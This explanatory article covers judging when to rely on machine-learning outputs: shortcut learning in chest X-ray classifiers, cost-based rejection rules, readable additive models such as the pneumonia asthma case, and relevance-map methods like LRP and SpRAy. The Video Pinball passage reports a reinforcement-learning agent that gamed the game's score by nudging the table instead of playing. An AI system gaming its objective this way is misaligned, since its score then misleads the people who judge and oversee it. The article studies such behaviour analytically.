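# Using knowledge of how a model works to decide when to rely on its outputs

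## What it means to rely on a model's output

A machine-learning model, such as a clinical risk model, an image classifier or a language model, finds patterns in example data and applies them to new cases. Developers usually judge these models by their accuracy on test data, which are examples held back from training. Even when a model scores well, its users still have to decide when it is safe to act on an output and when someone should check it first. Knowing how the model works, and in particular what it computes its outputs from, can help them decide.

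A chest X-ray classifier shows why that knowledge matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest. Its AUROC on the test films was 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 on those films and 0.77 on the films without one.

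So the network did best on patients who had already been diagnosed. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated. A hospital that bought the network to catch new cases would get its worst performance on those cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later supported the suspicion that the drain itself raises the score. Its classifiers gave higher confidence to films with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

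### Reliance and trust

Relying on a model's output means acting on it without checking it independently. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator can trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to engage it. Lee and See describe failures from both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, whereas some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

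People also rely on systems they say they do not trust. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, in which only 46% were willing to trust AI. Of those who answered about work, 66% reported relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The two percentages may describe different groups of respondents, so they should not be subtracted, but they make it hard to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

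Appropriate reliance is usually defined by results. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as Raees and Papangelis also define them. But nobody knows at the time which advice is incorrect, and a person who follows a model that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept an error without having decided badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses probabilities. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. It compares this with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose on the same information, and splits the person's losses into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other, called discrimination loss, comes from following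 it in the wrong cases.

Their measure is narrower than reliance in the sense above, since it assumes that the person has already formed a view. But the distinction between how often people rely on a model and whether they do so in the right cases applies to both. Two radiologists might each side with a model in 70% of disagreements, and one might do far better by choosing the right cases. Knowledge of how the model works mostly affects that choice.

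### Calibration, shifted data and shortcuts

Many models attach a probability to each output, and that looks like a ready-made guide to reliance. It is one if the probabilities have good calibration, that is, if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the films scored 0.9, about nine in ten should show the disease. (Research on trust uses the same word for the match between a person's trust and a machine's ability, which is a different matter.)

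A model is calibrated for a particular population. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that a calibrated model's average score must equal the prevalence of the disease in the data used for calibration. If the prevalence changes, the scores become wrong, even if sick and healthy patients look the same as before. The corrected odds are the score's odds multiplied by the new prevalence odds and divided by the old ones. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 at a clinic where three in four patients have the disease. At a clinic where one in four has it, the prevalence odds are nine times lower, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1 and the score should be 0.5.

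A change in prevalence is one kind of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Scanners, patients and treatment practices can also change, and then the model's rankings may become less accurate, as well as its probabilities. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.87 on X-rays from the same collection as its training data and 0.74 on X-rays from another collection. External validation means measuring a model's performance on data from places, times or groups that were not used to build it.

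Some models lose accuracy under a shift because they depend on a shortcut, a cue (such as the chest drain) that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows well only when they are standing on grass. The paper also describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these images equally well by shape, number of white pixels or position, and it learned to use position. Testing it on new images with the same layout could not reveal this, because all three rules give the same answers on them. Performance fell to guessing only when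 the experimenters moved the shapes. Collecting more data from the same source does not help if the new data contains the same cue.

Classifiers built on newer, larger models can still rely on shortcuts in their training data. Kina and Petersen built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax films contained a drain, then tested on films of sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. A conventional network scored an AUROC of 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain as more likely to have a pneumothorax than a sick patient without one. Classifiers built on two large pretrained medical image models did better, at 0.57 and 0.64, but both scored about 0.89 when the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. The researchers created the imbalance on purpose and tested on only 100 films per dataset,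 so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in hospitals.

A model that gives right answers by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated Hans in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans had been reading small changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps reached the right number. More performances of the usual kind would never have exposed this. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applies the name to models, including an image classifier that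 recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

### Kinds of insight into a model

Mechanistic insight is knowledge of what a model computes its outputs from, either for one input or for the model as a whole. People get it through several methods, which give them different information.

- Some models, such as a short list of rules or a points score, are small enough to read in full, and reading one shows what it will do with any input.
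- An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output; for an image, people draw the scores as a heatmap over the pixels, called a relevance map.
- A counterfactual input is a copy of a real input with one thing changed, say a chest film with the drain erased, and the output shows whether that thing made a difference.
- A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation, so finding one shows how the model gets from input to output on some task.
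- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as correctness, from a model's internal activations, and its success shows that the information is there, though not that the model uses it.

An attribution explains why the model gave one particular output, and that explanation may not hold for the next input. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of ships, where the same network relied on the wheelhouse in one picture and on the sails or the bow in others. In a linear model, by contrast, each feature has the same weight for every input.

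### When to accept an output

Suppose that a review costs c and an accepted error costs L, in the same units, and that p is the probability that a given output is correct. Accepting the output costs (1 − p)L on average. Sending it to review costs c. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L

With c = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.95. An output with p = 0.97 has an expected loss of 3, which is less than c, so it is not worth reviewing. Review is worthwhile at p = 0.90, where the expected loss is 10.

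The rule goes back to papers by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with the cost of an error set to 1, which is equivalent to dividing both costs by L. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the branch of machine learning that grew from it, in which models can abstain and hand a case to a human expert. Raising the threshold reduces accepted errors but requires more reviews, so the best threshold depends on the costs of each. L can differ between outputs. Missing an untreated pneumothorax does far more harm than a false alarm, so a negative reading needs a higher p than a positive one before anyone accepts it unchecked.

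The rule assumes that review always finds the error, but real reviewers miss some. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL), and with d = 0.8 it falls from 0.95 to about 0.94. It falls further if reviewers sometimes overturn correct outputs. In both cases, the threshold falls because review is less worthwhile, not because the accepted outputs are safer.

The user does not need an exact value for p, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). Mechanistic insight rarely yields a number, but it can still inform the decision because it can sometimes show that a case falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

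### Where the probability comes from

The model's average accuracy on test data can be the wrong value for p, because it covers a mixture of cases and the user is judging one output. A model that is always right on nine-tenths of its inputs and right 60% of the time on the rest averages 96%. That average clears a threshold of 0.95 even when the current input is of the kind the model gets right only 60% of the time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that large subgroups dominate such averages and hide small ones. In their data, a positive call was correct 90% of the time for films with drains and 60% for films without. The average also depends on the mixture, so it changes when the model is used on a ward with fewer treated patients.

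The model's own confidence is specific to the case, but it can come from the same shortcut. On a test set balanced for drains, Kina and Petersen found one classifier overconfident on films with a drain and underconfident on films without. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) raise a further problem for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that training and evaluation reward these models for guessing when they are uncertain. In terms of the accept-or-review rule, a test that gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer sets c equal to L. The threshold then drops to zero and every guess is worth making, so a confident answer is weak evidence about p.

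A reject option may not solve this problem by itself. Such systems are designed to detect ambiguous inputs, which lie near the boundary between classes, and novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. A chest X-ray without a drain may be neither, and a network that relies on drains may confidently call it healthy. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) proves an error rate for accepted predictions without assuming a particular distribution of the data. But the proof requires every ordering of the examples to be equally probable, and a move to a new hospital can break that condition.

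A user who knows what the model relies on can tell which cases to separate. Once users know that the drain is the cue, they can measure accuracy separately on films with and without drains and take p from the new film's group. They may also be able to correct the scores. Kina and Petersen rescaled their conventional network's outputs separately for the two groups, without retraining. The AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on films where the cue had misled the network, but fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on films where it had helped. The method requires knowing whether each film shows a drain.

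The opening case raises an objection to this argument, because the radiologist found the drain problem by reading the network's errors, without looking inside the network. Careful testing can therefore expose a shortcut, provided that the test data include cases with the cue but not the disease, or the disease but not the cue, and that somebody thinks to sort by the cue. Inspecting the model is worthwhile only if it reveals cues that nobody thought of, or reveals them before the errors reach patients.

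Deciding how far to rely on a model has a natural order. People first look for the basis of its outputs. Whatever they find is only a hypothesis, so they next test it, for example by removing the suspected cue and seeing whether the output changes. They then measure performance on new data, because a cue may be harmless where the model will work, and because external validation can reveal failures that inspection missed. With both kinds of evidence, the people responsible can repair the model, withdraw it, or set limits on its use by stating the conditions under which others may accept its outputs without review. (Under a proposal called microscope AI, they would never deploy the model and would only learn from its internals.) Checking single outputs comes last, because a user cannot tell whether a case falls within the limits until somebody has set them.

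## Reading a model that is built to be read

The basis of a model's outputs is easiest to find when the model is simple enough to read. A linear model is simple enough, but it often fits badly because it has to treat every extra year of age, for example, as adding the same amount of risk. Generalized additive models drop that restriction and are still readable. They suit tabular data, where each column holds something people already understand, such as age or blood pressure.

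### Curves that add up

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version with pairwise interactions, called a GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. Each f_j is a function of one feature and can take almost any shape, and each f_ij is a function of two features. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions add up. For a risk model, that scale is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every f_j is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

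Because the model adds its terms together, a plot of f_j shows what that feature contributes by itself for every patient, and a heat map does the same for a pair of features. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means more risk than average and a negative value means less. If a patient's risk is 10%, or −2.2 in log odds, a feature that adds 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises the risk to 23%.

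The fitting software starts with the single-feature terms, usually building each from many shallow decision trees. It then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining error and adds the best few. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Ten of those pairs were included, for a total of 56 terms. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an open-source implementation of the same idea.

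### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team chose logistic regression. On one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

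The reason came from a less accurate model, a set of rules learned from the same patients. One rule held that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they probably noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. Their care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that care.

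If the rules had picked up this pattern, the neural network surely had too. The team knew they could fix it by retraining without the asthma patients, removing the asthma feature or changing those patients' labels. But they set the network aside because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, it might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but anyone could find the weight responsible and change it.

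Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the 1990s project had missed. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these effects too. The findings support the decision to set the network aside, but only indirectly, because nobody established what the network itself had learned.

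The age curve was flat up to 50, climbed slowly until 66 and then steeply until about 90. It also had small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the first may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second could mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact. An apparent fall in risk after 100 was probably overfitting, because the data contained so few patients of that age. The heart-rate curve revealed that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered normal rates as zero.

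The same paper describes a second, much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It used 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 from the following year for testing, and 3,956 features. The AUCs on both tasks were:

| Model | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
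| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

Making the models readable barely reduced their accuracy on either task. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study closely, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score. Two patients each had a predicted risk of about 93%. For one, the largest terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. For the other, they were drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy, and the top six together more than quadrupled the odds of readmission. These per-input explanations are exact, since the contributions are the numbers the model adds up. They are less useful for finding a fault that affects many patients slightly, because its term may never reach the top of anyone's list.

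### From a curve to a decision

In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends training first on all the raw features, including the suspect ones, and giving missing values their own code. Bad patterns then show up in model terms that people can see. A data scientist and a domain expert go through the curves together and ask what could have produced anything that looks wrong, such as biology, treatment, a recording habit or chance. Jumps at round numbers, for instance, almost always come from human rules and policies. Depending on the answer, they keep the term, edit it, drop it or fix the data.

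In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe a physician using their tool, GAM Changer, to edit a model trained to predict which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The physician kept the model's temperature curve high at both ends because fever and hypothermia are both signs of sepsis. The curve also had a peak near 96°F, which the physician replaced with a straight line because nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F. A dip between 103 and 104°F may have come from doctors delaying treatment to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened it, worried that a child with a temperature in that range would not trigger an alert.

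The tool saves each edit with a note of the reason and lets the user undo it. It also recalculates accuracy for chosen subgroups, because an edit can affect some people more than others. For example, changing the curve for very old patients mostly affects women, who live longer.

An expert's guess about what produced a curve can sometimes be checked. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to intensive-care records. Risk was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and fell at higher levels. Treatment records from the same hospital showed that use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. That is good evidence that treatment caused the fall, although the researchers say only prospective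 studies can establish it.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pair plots from EBMs are often too complex to compare with domain knowledge, and restricts each pair term to a simple bell-shaped bump. On six benchmarks, the restricted model was nearly as accurate as ordinary GA2Ms. But smooth curves can miss useful evidence, such as the sudden jumps that reveal a treatment threshold, so Lengerich and colleagues chose tree-based curves.

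### Right for an insurer, dangerous for triage

Caruana points out that whether the asthma rule is right depends on what the model is for. An insurer setting money aside needs to know how likely patients are to die given the care they normally receive. Asthma patients die less often under that care, so asthma is a legitimate predictor and the rule improves the insurer's estimate. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. Asthma is a shortcut in triage because the records only show the risk under normal care, and using the model for admissions would change the care that made the rule true.

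Ordinary testing cannot tell these cases apart. The patients in the test set received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so the rule raises the model's score. Removing the rule may lower the AUC, but that drop would not show that removing it was a mistake. External validation at a second hospital could also miss the problem if that hospital treats asthma patients aggressively too.

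### What an edit cannot fix

Deleting the asthma term removes a misleading number but doesn't supply the correct one. In pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals, Lengerich and colleagues estimated that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the term lowers the prediction to about 8%. Setting the term to zero returns the prediction to 10%, which assumes that asthma makes no difference. If the true risk without hospital care were 25%, the term should be about +1.1, but the records contain hardly any patients from whom that could be estimated. Caruana gives a simpler example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its data can't be used to estimate what would happen without it. An expert who corrects the model therefore has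 to rely on clinical judgement or outside evidence.

Correlated features cause a second problem. Suppose two conditions always occur together and jointly lower the score by 0.4. The fitting procedure could assign −0.4 to one and nothing to the other, or −0.2 to each, and the predictions would be identical. Deleting the first condition's term would remove the whole effect in one case and half of it in the other. Real features overlap less, but the pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma, and the term for either could account for part of the effect. Any pair term that includes asthma needs checking too.

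Removing the asthma column and retraining can make matters worse, because the new model may shift the effect onto features that correlate with asthma, where nobody is looking for it. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining changes the remaining curves, so Caruana advises keeping suspect features during training and editing their terms afterwards. The editor also has to find every faulty term. In the interview, Caruana describes a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway whom such a model would rate as low-risk. Correcting only the asthma term would leave two other errors in place.

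### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building a second model to explain an opaque one. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. It may even use different features from the original. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

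A model with many inputs is also more exposed to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, roughly 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, which predicted about as accurately on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones where the data are structured and the features meaningful, although many people assume otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally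 accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expert time and computation to build, but considers a flawed decision worse.

The argument about faithfulness is a convincing reason not to treat an explanation as a full account of a model, but a weaker reason not to use explanations at all. An imperfect explanation can still point to a shortcut that a later test confirms.

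### Accuracy against current models

Recent evidence only partly supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and found that additive models often perform only modestly worse than neural networks, and are most competitive on smaller datasets.

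The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables so they can make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that compares methods on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. In the October 2026 standings, reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), the best EBM configuration scored 1,254, well above linear models at 988. LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree method, scored 1,411, and the top foundation model scored 1,957. By those ratings, that EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets and the top model on about 2%.

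Elo ratings show how often a method wins but not by how much. The leaderboard also reports each method's average gap to the best result on each dataset, which was 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for the top model. On average, the EBM performs slightly worse than boosted trees and considerably worse than the best foundation models. The difference may still be negligible on a particular task, so the comparison needs repeating for each application.

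TabArena uses only datasets where a random split into training and test data is appropriate, and on such data something like the asthma rule would improve a model's score. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one form of distribution shift by removing a connected region from the training data in each of 40 regression datasets, then testing on that region. Their own spline-based GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This suggests that smooth additive curves extrapolate better to regions missing from the training data, but the experiment did not cover correlations that change between training and use, which is how the asthma rule would fail.

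In medicine, researchers are still weighing EBMs against opaque models. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, which uses Ontario data, describes EBMs as sacrificing accuracy for explainability. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* compares an EBM with three other methods. The models were trained on patients from 2014 to 2021 and tested on patients from 2022 and 2023, which is closer to real use than a random split.

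The people who rely on such a model may never read it themselves. Caruana says in the interview that many clinicians just want a red, yellow or green light, and would look further only if the model's output differed strongly from their own judgment. Whoever vets the model before release must then read it. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), for example, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues involved clinicians in inspecting the trained model.

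### Images and text

Additive models work poorly on raw images and text. A curve for one pixel's brightness reveals almost nothing, because a pixel's meaning depends on many others. A chest drain can appear in different places on an X-ray, and no sum of single-pixel and two-pixel terms describes it well. Words also change meaning with their context. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many features.

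Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder to define. But Rudin maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Such a model might compare parts of a new image with stored examples. That makes its reasoning easier to follow, but a person still has to work out what the network treats as similar.

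The pneumonia GA2M used chest X-rays only as a short list of findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe. If a neural network supplied those findings, every curve in the GA2M would still be readable, but the network could be basing a finding on a chest drain visible in the X-ray rather than on the condition itself.

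## Finding the strategies a model uses across a dataset

An image classifier has no curves to read, so researchers work backwards from its outputs, starting with relevance maps. Each map covers only one output, so they compare the maps for hundreds or thousands of images and look for recurring patterns. Each pattern suggests a strategy, and a person has to judge whether that strategy makes sense for the task.

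### Sharing one output among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one way to make relevance maps. It treats the model's score f(x) for an image x, such as its score for "horse", as a quantity of relevance to divide among the pixels. The shares have to add up to the score, a requirement called conservation:

Σ R_p = f(x)

R_p is the relevance of pixel p. LRP divides the score one layer at a time, from the output back to the pixels. If neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j through a connection with weight w_ij, it contributes a_i w_ij to j. LRP shares j's relevance among its inputs in proportion to these contributions:

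R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj] R_j

The sum over k covers every neuron that feeds j, and the sum over j adds up what neuron i receives from all the neurons it feeds.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 has two inputs. The first has activation 2 and weight 3, so it contributes 6. The second has activation 1 and weight 2, so it contributes 2. The first input gets six-eighths of the relevance, which is 3, and the second gets 1. If the second weight were −2, the contributions and the shares would both be 6 and −2. The shares would still add up to 4, but the second input would count as evidence against the output.

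The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With a second weight of −5.9, the contributions add up to only 0.1 and the shares are 240 and −236. Researchers therefore use variants. One adds a small constant to the denominator. Another counts only positive contributions, which would give the first input all 4 units in both examples with a negative weight. The map depends partly on which variant is used. Conservation does not make a map correct, since many other ways of dividing the score would also add up to it.

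### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image. The other was a deep network already trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

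The deep network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted mostly the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a widely used benchmark.

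The same classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. Boats that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat", and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

### Grouping the maps

Reading maps one by one is slow, and a strategy that the model uses on only some images is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups before anyone looks at them. It works as follows:

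1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and normalise them. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and found that grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, which produces a similarity graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, and look for a gap between the small eigenvalues and the rest.
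5. Divide the maps into clusters, using the number of small eigenvalues as a guide to how many there are.
6. Have a person look at the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If four maps have one link between A and B and another between C and D, the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a link between B and C changes them to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The second value is no longer zero but is still well below the third, which suggests two loosely connected groups. Real maps rarely separate completely, so researchers look for a gap like this, which disappears if the groups overlap heavily.

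The analysis found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One used the horse and rider, and another used hurdles and other features of riding competitions. The other two used the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The deep network's maps formed a single connected group. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by scene and colour.

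SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. Aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky, and padding those photographs produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. In one cluster of aeroplane maps, much of the relevance fell on these strips. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane scores, while sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score of photographs that contained no aeroplane. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, but this partial shortcut could cause false alarms if someone used the network with a camera pointed at the sky.

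### A sound strategy and an exploit

Inspection can also show that a strategy is reasonable. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks that had learned to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They saved each network at 200 points during training and divided each object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen. An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 20% of the relevance scores 20.

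The ball became important to the network first, followed by the paddle. After about 40 of the 200 stages, relevance began to rise at the sides of the wall, where the network was learning to dig a tunnel. A ball that goes through the tunnel bounces around above the wall and scores quickly, and good human players use the same strategy. Maps based on gradients, which show how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, would have missed this development because they gave the tunnel no weight.

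A network with a sound strategy can still fail in some situations. If the Breakout network lost a ball late in the game while the paddle was far from the centre, it kept trying to move the paddle and never launched a new ball. The game continued only because the software replaced a tenth of the network's moves with random ones. The researchers think the network's training included too few screens with almost no bricks left.

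In Video Pinball, the network scored above human level without using the flippers. It nudged the table, gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty, to steer the ball through one target four times and earn an extra ball. It then bounced the ball through another target to score for as long as possible. The maps showed within one game that the flippers received no relevance, whereas someone who only watched would have needed many more games to be sure. As with the asthma rule, whether this is a fault depends on what the network is used for. The strategy scores very well in this version of the game, but it would fail on a real table, where a few strong pushes end the turn, or after an update that limited nudging.

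### Searching a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, but ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) ranks the ImageNet classes by how clearly their clusters separate, so a person can start with the classes that have the most distinct groups of maps. The ranking score compares the distance between clusters with the spread within each one.

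They checked the ranking by examining the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of a suspicious cue, but some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one too. The suspicious clusters included garbage trucks with a watermark in the corner, cartons with Chinese characters printed across the picture, and stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins, where the mannequin's head received much of the relevance. Another cluster showed the same computer-generated laptop with different designs on its lid.

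A faulty cluster can be less distinct than the legitimate ones. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the third most distinct contained men's bare upper bodies. No formula could determine which of these was a legitimate basis for the label.

A cue that stands out in the maps may also have little effect on accuracy. Anders and colleagues found that their network's accuracy hardly fell when they added the garbage-truck watermark to every validation image, but collapsed when they added the cut lines that appear in many pictures labelled "jigsaw puzzle". They also developed ways to make a network less sensitive to a known cue.

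### Flaws that pass from one model to many

The classifiers discussed so far learned from labeled images. Many newer systems begin with a foundation model, which developers train on a large collection of images without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and other developers build their own classifiers using these representations. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in these shared models.

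A foundation model has no score for "horse" to trace back, but it does have a measure of how similar two images are. To compute it, one multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the products. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

Φ_k(x) is the kth number in the representation of image x. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each region's relevance in the first image by each region's relevance in the second.

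Suppose one of these numbers is 4 for the first X-ray, with 3 units coming from printed text and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 2, with 1.5 from text and 0.5 from the lungs. This number adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the similarity. The text-to-text pair accounts for 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 of that, the two text-to-lung pairs for 1.5 each, and the lung-to-lung pair for 0.5. The model would be treating the X-rays as similar mainly because both have text on them.

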